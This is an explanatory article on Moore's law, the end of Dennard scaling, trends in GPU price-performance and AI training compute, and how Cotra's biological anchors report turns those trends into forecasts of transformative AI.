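# Moore's law and hardware trends as a basis for AI forecasting

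## Moore's law: what was forecast, what held and what slowed

Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive start from the price of computation. Forecasters extend the historical trend in that price, combine it with a projection of how much developers will spend, and estimate the year when someone could afford to train a system of a given ability. They trust the price trend largely because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval.

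A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. Price-performance is how much computing speed a dollar buys, in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. A quantity that grows by a factor of g per year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years, so growth of 41% a year means a doubling time of two years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

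### The forecast of 1965 and its revision

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. An integrated circuit, which combines several components on one piece of silicon, still cost much more than the same components on a hand-wired board. Almost the only buyers were NASA and the US military, according to Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that integration would nevertheless become the cheap way to buy electronics. The doubling that made him famous was a claim about cost that formed part of this argument.

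Suppose a chip costs C to make and package, carries n components, and comes out of the factory working with probability Y(n), the yield. Then

cost per working component = C / (n × Y(n)).

When the number of components on a circuit, n, is small, adding more hardly changes the yield. The components share the same silicon and package, so the cost per component falls almost in proportion to 1/n. But a bigger circuit covers more silicon, and a single random flaw can ruin it. Past some n, the yield drops faster than n rises, and the cost per component rises. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

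Moore observed a yearly doubling in the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, not in the largest number that could fit on a chip. His evidence was thin. He drew a line through five data points, which according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* ran from 1959 to 1964. The line began with a single transistor and ended near 64 components, a product that Fairchild had not yet released. Ten more doublings would give 64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536, hence his forecast of 65,000 components by 1975.

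Moore's forecast proved remarkably accurate. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components. Moore later counted nine doublings where he had predicted ten, as the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) reported, and nine doublings from 64 components gives about 32,800. He had not expected such accuracy, and recalled in an interview for Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* that he had no sense of how precise the extrapolation would be, since his argument about falling costs did not depend on precision.

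Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then divided the growth into its sources. Sixteen annual doublings since 1959 make a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 (about 4.3 doublings) and finer lines a factor of 32 (5 doublings), or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 (roughly 6.7 doublings) came from what he called "cleverness", chiefly layouts that wasted less of the surface. Moore thought that cleverness could add little more, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its elements about as tightly as possible. Larger chips and finer lines alone give 9.3 doublings over sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. He suggested that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

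The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive, not from either paper. He reasoned that computer performance would double every 18 months because chips would have twice as many transistors every two years and each transistor would also switch faster. The news report *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* quotes Moore as saying "House said 18 months, not me" and puts the actual doubling time for computer power at around 20 months.

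### How an observation became a plan

How well Moore's law held depends on who chooses the data. Mollick (2006) argues that the law looks so accurate because people kept redefining it. Moore's 1975 graph includes no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he found none close to the potential limit of complexity. Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 as though it described circuits in general. Later writers applied the law to memory-chip density and then to processor speed. Even Moore's 1975 revision, which forecast a slowdown around 1980, was right for a partly wrong reason. Charge-coupled memories failed because natural radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came immediately.

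Memory chip density followed a strong trend, though one less regular than popular accounts of Moore's law suggest. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s and found that density doubled every 26 months. The curve accounted for 76% of the variation.

Progress was regular partly because firms aimed to keep it so. A chip maker can shrink its transistors only if its suppliers have the right materials and machines ready in the same year, and the suppliers must start work long before then. Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law across the industry and set up national and later international roadmaps that gave suppliers a direction and a timetable. Moore told Scientific American that the law had in one respect become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they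 had to keep up with it to remain competitive and spent accordingly.

Coordination makes a trend steadier than separate inventions would, but the trend then depends on firms still finding the rising costs of research and factories worthwhile. According to HPCwire, the roadmap's final edition, in 2016, predicted that shrinking transistors further would become uneconomical in 2021, but that Moore's law would continue by other means.

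### Dennard scaling and its end

For thirty years, more transistors meant faster computers. This does not happen automatically, and it was thanks to a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Under this rule, engineers divide every length in a transistor, its voltage V and its current I by the same factor k.

- The transistor's power is voltage times current. It becomes (V/k) × (I/k) = VI/k².
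- Its area A is length times width, so it becomes A/k².
- Power per unit area is therefore (VI/k²) / (A/k²) = VI/A, exactly what it was before.

When transistor lengths and voltage both shrink by a factor of k, the same area holds k² times as many transistors and gives off no more heat. Each transistor also switches k times faster. The charge needed to switch it is its capacitance times its voltage, and both fall by k, so the charge falls by k², while the current that delivers it falls only by k. A typical generation shrank lengths to 0.7 of their former size (k ≈ 1.4), which gave twice as many transistors in the same area and a clock about 40% faster, on the same power.

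The rule failed in the mid-2000s because voltage stopped shrinking. A transistor needs a threshold voltage to turn on, and this does not scale down with size. Below about 100 nanometres, electrons also began to leak through transistors that were supposed to be off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. Switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. If voltage stays fixed while frequency still rises by k, the power of each transistor stays constant and power per area grows by k², doubling every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, power per area grows by k.

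Intel cancelled two processor designs in 2004 after running into this limit. Clock speeds have since stalled at a few billion cycles per second, and designers have used the extra transistors for parallelism, first by putting several processor cores on a chip. Parallelism speeds up a program only if the program can be divided into parts that run at the same time. It also does not remove the heat problem, so part of a modern chip must stay idle at any moment. Designers have therefore also built specialized chips that do one kind of work well. The most important of these for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many simple arithmetic units running in parallel, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time.

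The slowdown shows up in energy efficiency. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, starting with vacuum-tube computers. When Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found a doubling time of about 2.6 years after 2000. The slower rate reduces the gain over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

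### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said it was alive. Both could be right, since Huang was talking about cost. Nvidia pays other firms to manufacture its chips, and silicon wafers had become much more expensive. Intel makes its own chips and had new manufacturing generations to sell. Intel's *Moore's Law* quotes the company's head of technology development as confident of keeping the law going "for the next decade or longer", but the goal on that page is a trillion transistors on a *package*, which can hold several chips.

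Density on a single chip has clearly slowed. The gap between Intel's generations lengthened from 23 months to 27, 28 and then 30, by the count of Fortune (2017), and in 2015 Intel's chief executive Brian Krzanich conceded that the pace was now closer to two and a half years, Fortune (2015) reported. The newest generations look worse. The 3-nanometre process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2023 made the densest chips only about 35% denser, which a two-year doubling would have delivered in some ten months. For the generation that followed, TSMC's 2-nanometre process and Intel's 18A, both firms claim a gain of just under 20% in the density of on-chip memory. Main memory now takes about a decade to double. (Names such as "3-nanometre" are labels and no longer measure any part of the transistor.)

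Defenders of the law reasonably answer that engineers have found other ways to save space. Routing power through the back of the chip, for instance, shrinks a circuit without making its smallest features smaller. The industry's current roadmap has delayed one target for line spacing from 2028 to 2033, and gives as one reason that such changes, along with better packaging, have made finer lines less urgent. It is hard to tell from the roadmap alone whether progress has levelled off or is continuing by other means.

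Cost per transistor is closer to what Moore was originally writing about. For decades the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon stayed roughly constant, so every increase in density made transistors cheaper. But Mack, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2015, reported that over the previous decade cost per area had risen about 10% a year while area per transistor fell about 25% a year. At those rates, the cost of a transistor fell 17.5% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825) and halved every 3.6 years, compared with every 2.4 years if cost per area had stayed constant. Mack thought transistors might stop getting cheaper in 2015. Outsiders can only estimate the cost per transistor for the newest generations, because manufacturers do not publish what they charge for a wafer. They can still calculate the break-even point. If memory density rises by 20%, a bit of on-chip memory gets cheaper only if the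 price of a square centimetre of finished silicon rises by less than 20%.

Price-performance is further removed from transistor counts, since it also depends on how designers use the transistors and what sellers charge. *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017), by the forecasting project AI Impacts, examined it directly, focusing on GPUs because they were by far the cheapest source of computation. It compared the theoretical peak speed of Nvidia and AMD chips with their launch prices, and separately used archived lists of the best-value GPUs to track results on Passmark, a commercial benchmark. The launch-price data suggested that a dollar bought ten times more computation every 10 to 16 years. The Passmark data gave about 12 years, a doubling time of 3.7 years. The trend had been tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, and tenfold every eight years over 75 years.

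Grace (2017), who announced the result, cautioned that the data contained conflicting prices and benchmarks. These conflicts matter little when a trend spans ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but they can obscure a change of half an order of magnitude over a few years. AI Impacts also found no slowing within its recent data. The slowdown appears only when those data are compared with older series, which used somewhat different measures. Grace still thought it was probably real. A larger GPU dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later gave a doubling time of 2.46 years, much closer to the 75-year pace than to the 2017 figure. The exceptionally fast growth of the preceding decades seems to have ended.

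### Why the price of computation is the useful quantity

The amount of training compute a developer can buy with a given budget depends on the hardware's price-performance, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar. Hardware that delivers 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar and runs continuously for three years (about 10⁸ seconds) yields about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of purchase price, before accounting for electricity and idle time. This calculation does not include transistor count. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles but the cost per transistor stays the same, a fixed budget buys no more transistors than before. Price-performance can also improve with the same number of transistors if designers rearrange them to suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

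A forecast depends heavily on which trend it uses. Suppose a system needs a thousand times more computation than a given budget buys today, and neither the budget nor the training methods change. If computation gets ten times cheaper every four years, the system becomes affordable in 12 years. At the 75-year pace it takes 24 years, and at the pace AI Impacts measured on the Passmark data it takes 36 years.

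## How the growth of AI training compute is measured

Since about 2012, developers have spent more and more on their largest systems, and training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown far faster than Moore's two-year doubling. Researchers measure this growth by estimating each model's compute, because many developers do not publish it, and fitting a line through a chosen set of models. Published doubling times range from 3.4 months to more than three years, mostly because studies choose different models and dates.

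### Two ways to estimate training compute

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Where a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted operations. A network in training handles each example in two steps. A forward pass produces an answer, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much work, calculates how to adjust the network. The full cost is therefore three times that of the forward pass. The basic step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which counts as two FLOP. This gives

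training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto that won a major competition in 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. Its makers ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it rounded the inputs for print.

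The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and for GPUs OpenAI usually assumed a third. AlexNet's makers reported five to six days of training on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

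The two results differ by about 7%. This is closer than we should expect from this method, since the utilization figure is a guess. For another system in the study, the two methods gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

### A 300,000-fold increase

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, appeared in October 2017. OpenAI estimated that training it took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet had taken five years earlier. That is about 18 doublings, so an error of a factor of three, or 1.6 doublings, would have little effect on the estimated growth rate. On the trend line fitted to all 15 systems, compute doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced less than a sixfold increase over the same five years.

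A 2019 addendum extended the series back to 1959. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law, although OpenAI considered the older estimates accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Better chips explained part of the acceleration after 2012, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

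OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But it thought the growth could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and companies already owned large numbers of chips for running trained models. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

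### Replies: cost, returns and a possible stall

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates how long spending could keep up with the growth in training compute. Compute per run was growing tenfold about once a year, while computation became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Subtracting the two growth rates gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, so spending limits would be reached slightly sooner.) Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs, and assumed that the US government might spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on a single experiment. That is 20,000 times as much, a level the trend would reach in five to six years. A technology company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years. Only a further thousandfold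 fall in the price of computation, from specialized hardware, could extend the trend to about ten years.

Carey presented these figures as upper bounds, and growth slowed long before anyone reached them. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology. That would have meant a further 200,000-fold increase by 2023. GPT-4, the largest model of early 2023 by current estimates, used about 130 times as much compute as OpenAI had attributed to AlphaGo Zero.

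Many readers took the 2018 figures as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the figures could equally support the opposite conclusion. Observers already knew how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. Such growth would also be harder to sustain, so progress should slow soon. Garfinkel pointed out that people usually interpret rising inputs this way in other fields, such as drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially while the output of new drugs has stayed steady.

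Garfinkel allowed for one exception to the argument. If independent evidence, such as estimates of the computation in a human brain, showed how much compute a very capable system needs, then faster growth in compute would mean that such a system would arrive sooner, whatever the returns had been so far. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make every step of that case convincing.

The point about returns is logically sound, but the slowdown in progress that Garfinkel expected did not follow. Growth in compute slowed to about fivefold a year, and capabilities kept rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, includes an index that combines many benchmark scores. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without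 such reasoning.

The most direct challenge came from Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. Lyzhov added the largest newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required about 100 times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

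Readers of the post disputed one of the added points, the game-playing system AlphaStar. An earlier calculation had put its training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly on the trend. Lyzhov's figure was 2 × 10²³, which a commenter corrected to 6 × 10²². The estimates differed largely because a sentence in DeepMind's announcement left unclear whether each of 600 agents had trained for the full 14 days or for a small part of them.

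The compute estimate for the starting model matters even more. Lyzhov measures the stall from AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI's method estimated at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's current model list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times lower. The largest run on that list at the start of 2018 was a Google translation system from 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 used 47 times as much. If the revision is right, the largest run doubled between five and six times in Lyzhov's three years. Growth in OpenAI's period also looks less extreme, at about 14,000-fold from AlexNet to the end of 2017, or a doubling about every four and a half months.

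### More models, and which of them to count

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, three times as many as any earlier study. Training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022.

Much of the difference from OpenAI's 3.4 months comes from the dates covered. When the team limited its own data to September 2012 through December 2017, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months. It was 4.5 months from then until February 2022, and 5.7 months over the whole period. The doubling time is longer for the whole period than for either part because the line fitted to the later years starts below where the earlier one ends. The earlier line ends near 10²¹ FLOP, pulled up by DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, and the later line starts near 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

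Sevilla and colleagues instead thought that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, when big companies began to pay for training runs far above the general trend. The compute used by these 16 models doubled about every 10 months, while that of ordinary models kept doubling in just under six. On this view, OpenAI's line was so steep because it ran from the ordinary models up to the very large ones. The team admitted that it had first picked the large models by eye and chosen a numerical threshold afterwards, and that other interpretations were possible. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero again had a large effect on the results. A line through the seven to nine record-setting models since 2016 explained 66% of the variation with these two systems included, and 93% without them.

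In 2024 Epoch AI, which had taken over the dataset and tripled the number of estimates, dropped the separate large-scale group and defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at their release. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth was slower after about 2018, at 4.2-fold a year without the two AlphaGo systems and 3.3-fold with them. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until about 10²² FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters. The training compute of language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but they started far below the frontier. After they reached it in 2020, growth slowed to about fivefold a year.

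| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2018 | about 11× | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | the single largest run | 2018–2021 | under 1.3× | over 3 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | all milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
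| Epoch AI | top ten, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI tested how much these choices would have mattered to a forecaster by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. The data available then gave a growth rate of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models or 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating at those rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, falls inside the range, but the range spans almost an order of magnitude after less than three years.

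Training compute has become harder to estimate for individual models because developers now keep many details secret. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, still relies on counting operations or on working from the hardware used, with a typical utilization of 30–50%. Where neither method works, Epoch AI compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. *Estimation* warns that the resulting figures are useless for studying how compute affects benchmark scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is in the speculative group because it relies on second-hand reports.

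A few models determine the trend in training compute at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020 (90% interval). The largest training run it knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Either a developer has done such a run without disclosing it, or the largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend.

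### What a dollar of chips buys

Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 GPUs and similar chips that developers used in notable AI experiments between 2010 and 2023, and measured price-performance, or computing performance per dollar, for 33 of them. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years, which is growth of about 39% a year. The study used release prices where it could and otherwise estimated prices from cloud rental rates. It counted each chip model once, regardless of how many were sold.

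It also measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 binary digits. AI developers had been moving to 16-bit numbers, which need less circuitry, and chips with special units for 16-bit arithmetic ran roughly ten times faster. The 39% figure excludes this gain, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the measure was biased against chips built for AI.

For a newer estimate, published in 2026, Epoch AI asked what the average dollar actually bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 it calculated

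performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold),

summed over 24 chips. The chips on which buyers spend most therefore count most. In the third quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e offered about six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. But spending on it came to $0.17 billion, against $23 billion for the H100 and its close relative the H200, so it barely moved the average. (The comparison also flatters Google, which gets its own chips near cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin.) Performance here means operations per second times the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers scores the same on both.

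By this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year (90% interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, overlaps widely with the 2023 study's, so the two estimates do not show that progress has sped up.

Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending. Such a switch can happen only once per generation, and the twelve quarters include just one, but a longer comparison gives some reassurance. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, which makes it some 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that also works out at 49% a year.

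### How much comes from spending and how much from hardware

Training compute equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys, so the growth factors of the two multiply. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures have training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2,

close to the fivefold growth measured directly. Because the factors multiply, logarithms show how much each contributes. Cheaper computation supplies ln 1.49 / ln 5.2 ≈ 24% of the growth, and spending supplies the other 76%. With budgets frozen, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

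Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into physical factors. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and chose chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a log scale, the larger number of chips contributed about 41% of the growth, longer training 33% and faster chips 27%. The 27% is not comparable to the similar 24% above because it doesn't account for what the faster chips cost.

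The close match between 5.2 and 5 is weaker evidence than it looks. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023, while the dashboard gives no starting year for the cost trend. The units also differ, because Epoch AI counts every operation in a training run equally, whatever its precision, but its chip measure excludes gains from switching to lower-precision numbers. The 49% figure therefore leaves out the extra operations per dollar that a developer can gain by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

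The cost figure is probably the least settled of the three. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models, with the price of hardware spread over its useful life, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). If costs grew at that rate while compute grew fivefold a year, higher spending would account for 54% of the growth in compute and cheaper chips for 25%. Shorter number formats and better utilization would have to account for the remaining fifth.

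## How compute trends are turned into a date: the biological anchors report

To turn a growth rate for training compute into a date, forecasters also need an estimate of how much compute a system of a given ability requires. They have usually based this estimate on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and extended the hardware trend until a computer could match it. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s.

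Moravec's comparison concerns the computer that *runs* a mind. Modern AI must also be trained, which takes vastly more operations than a few seconds of use. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when developers could afford to *train* transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She had worked mostly on the structure of the forecast, and she called the numbers "very much in flux" when she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

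The structure is simple. Training such a model becomes affordable in the first year t when

S(t) × H(t) × A(t) ≥ R.

R is the training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. S(t) is the most any developer would spend on one training run in year t, H(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A(t) is the factor by which better methods have cut the requirement since 2020. Multiplying S by H gives training compute, and multiplying that by A gives effective compute, which accounts for algorithmic progress since the base year, 2020. Nobody knows R, so Cotra gave it a probability distribution. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by year t is the share of that distribution below the effective compute of year t.

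### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra built the distribution from six biological anchors, quantities taken from biology that might indicate how much compute is enough. Two of them are direct estimates of computation in nature. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. She estimated the evolution anchor by assuming about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, which gave a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

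The lifetime figure was about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra thought this was too low, because human designs are usually worse than natural ones and because a requirement that small implied a substantial chance that the compute used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar would already have been enough. She settled on a median of 10²⁸ FLOP.

The other four anchors start from the speed of the brain and ask what it would take to train a network that runs at about that speed:

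training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three to four words. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, at a rate that Cotra took from experiments and learning theory. The effective horizon length is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about one subjective second for predicting the next word, but could be millions for a skill whose results show only after months.

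Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the forecast. She split its range into three parts, each with its own neural network anchor: short (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, or up to 17 minutes), medium (up to a million seconds, or 12 days) and long (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years). The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

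| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000× |

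The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report. Cotra's own section on algorithms gives 10³¹ for the short horizon and 10³⁸ for the long one. The differences between these figures and the guide's are small compared with the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors.

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors 65% of the weight, including 30% for the medium-horizon anchor. The evolution and genome anchors got 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The median requirement falls within the range of the medium-horizon anchor, 11 or 12 orders of magnitude above the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

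### When someone could pay for it

Cotra expected spending on the most expensive training run to jump to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, and assumed the economy would grow 3% a year. She also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

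These inputs give 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025. The largest known run of that year, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Few five-year forecasts in this field have come so close, although errors in the two factors could have cancelled out.

The medium-horizon anchor in 2045 shows how the parts combine. The price of computation has halved eight times since 2025, so a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has reached its ceiling, by then about $440 billion, so the largest run is about 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Better methods have cut the requirement a thousandfold, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so the model has just become affordable.

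Cotra did this for every anchor and every year and added up the weighted results. The chance that transformative AI would be affordable was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chances for early years, because obstacles such as regulation could delay developers. She also thought it understated them for late years, because by then researchers would probably have found alternatives to scaling up 2020 methods.

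### A simplified calculation

A much cruder version shows which inputs matter. Suppose the gap between the effective compute of 2020 and the requirement is exactly 12 orders of magnitude, and that each input grows at a constant rate with no ceiling. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.4-fold a year. Hardware that halves in price every 2.5 years contributes a factor of 1.3, and 1.3 is also a fair average for Cotra's algorithmic rates. Then

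1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 per year, and 12 / log₁₀ 2.37 ≈ 32 years,

which gives 2052. The agreement with Cotra's median is partly luck, since the simplified version leaves out both the jump in spending before 2025 and the later ceilings, and these pull in opposite directions.

For comparison, John Crox collected measured growth rates in 2025, mostly from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports them as 3.6-fold a year for physical compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms, or 10.7-fold combined when calculated from the unrounded rates. Crox also counted longer training runs, which Cotra had ignored.

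| Yearly factors | Product | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 | 32 | 2052 |
| Cotra's, with hardware at 1.4 | 2.5 | 29.5 | about 2050 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms at 3.0 | 5.5 | 16 | 2036 |
| Crox's | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Raising the hardware factor to 1.4 moves the date by two to three years, while correcting the algorithmic factor alone moves it by sixteen years. (Alexander writes that Cotra expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, but her factors multiply to 2.4.) If physical compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI currently estimates, the last date becomes 2030.

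### How the estimate of algorithmic progress went wrong

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The 2019 model needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. Across the six models, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

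Cotra then assumed a slower rate, with the compute needed halving every two to three and a half years. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers were working directly to raise. No transformative model existed for researchers to improve in this way, so progress towards one would have to come as a by-product of work on other tasks. Such a model might also need progress in vision, language and movement at once. Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

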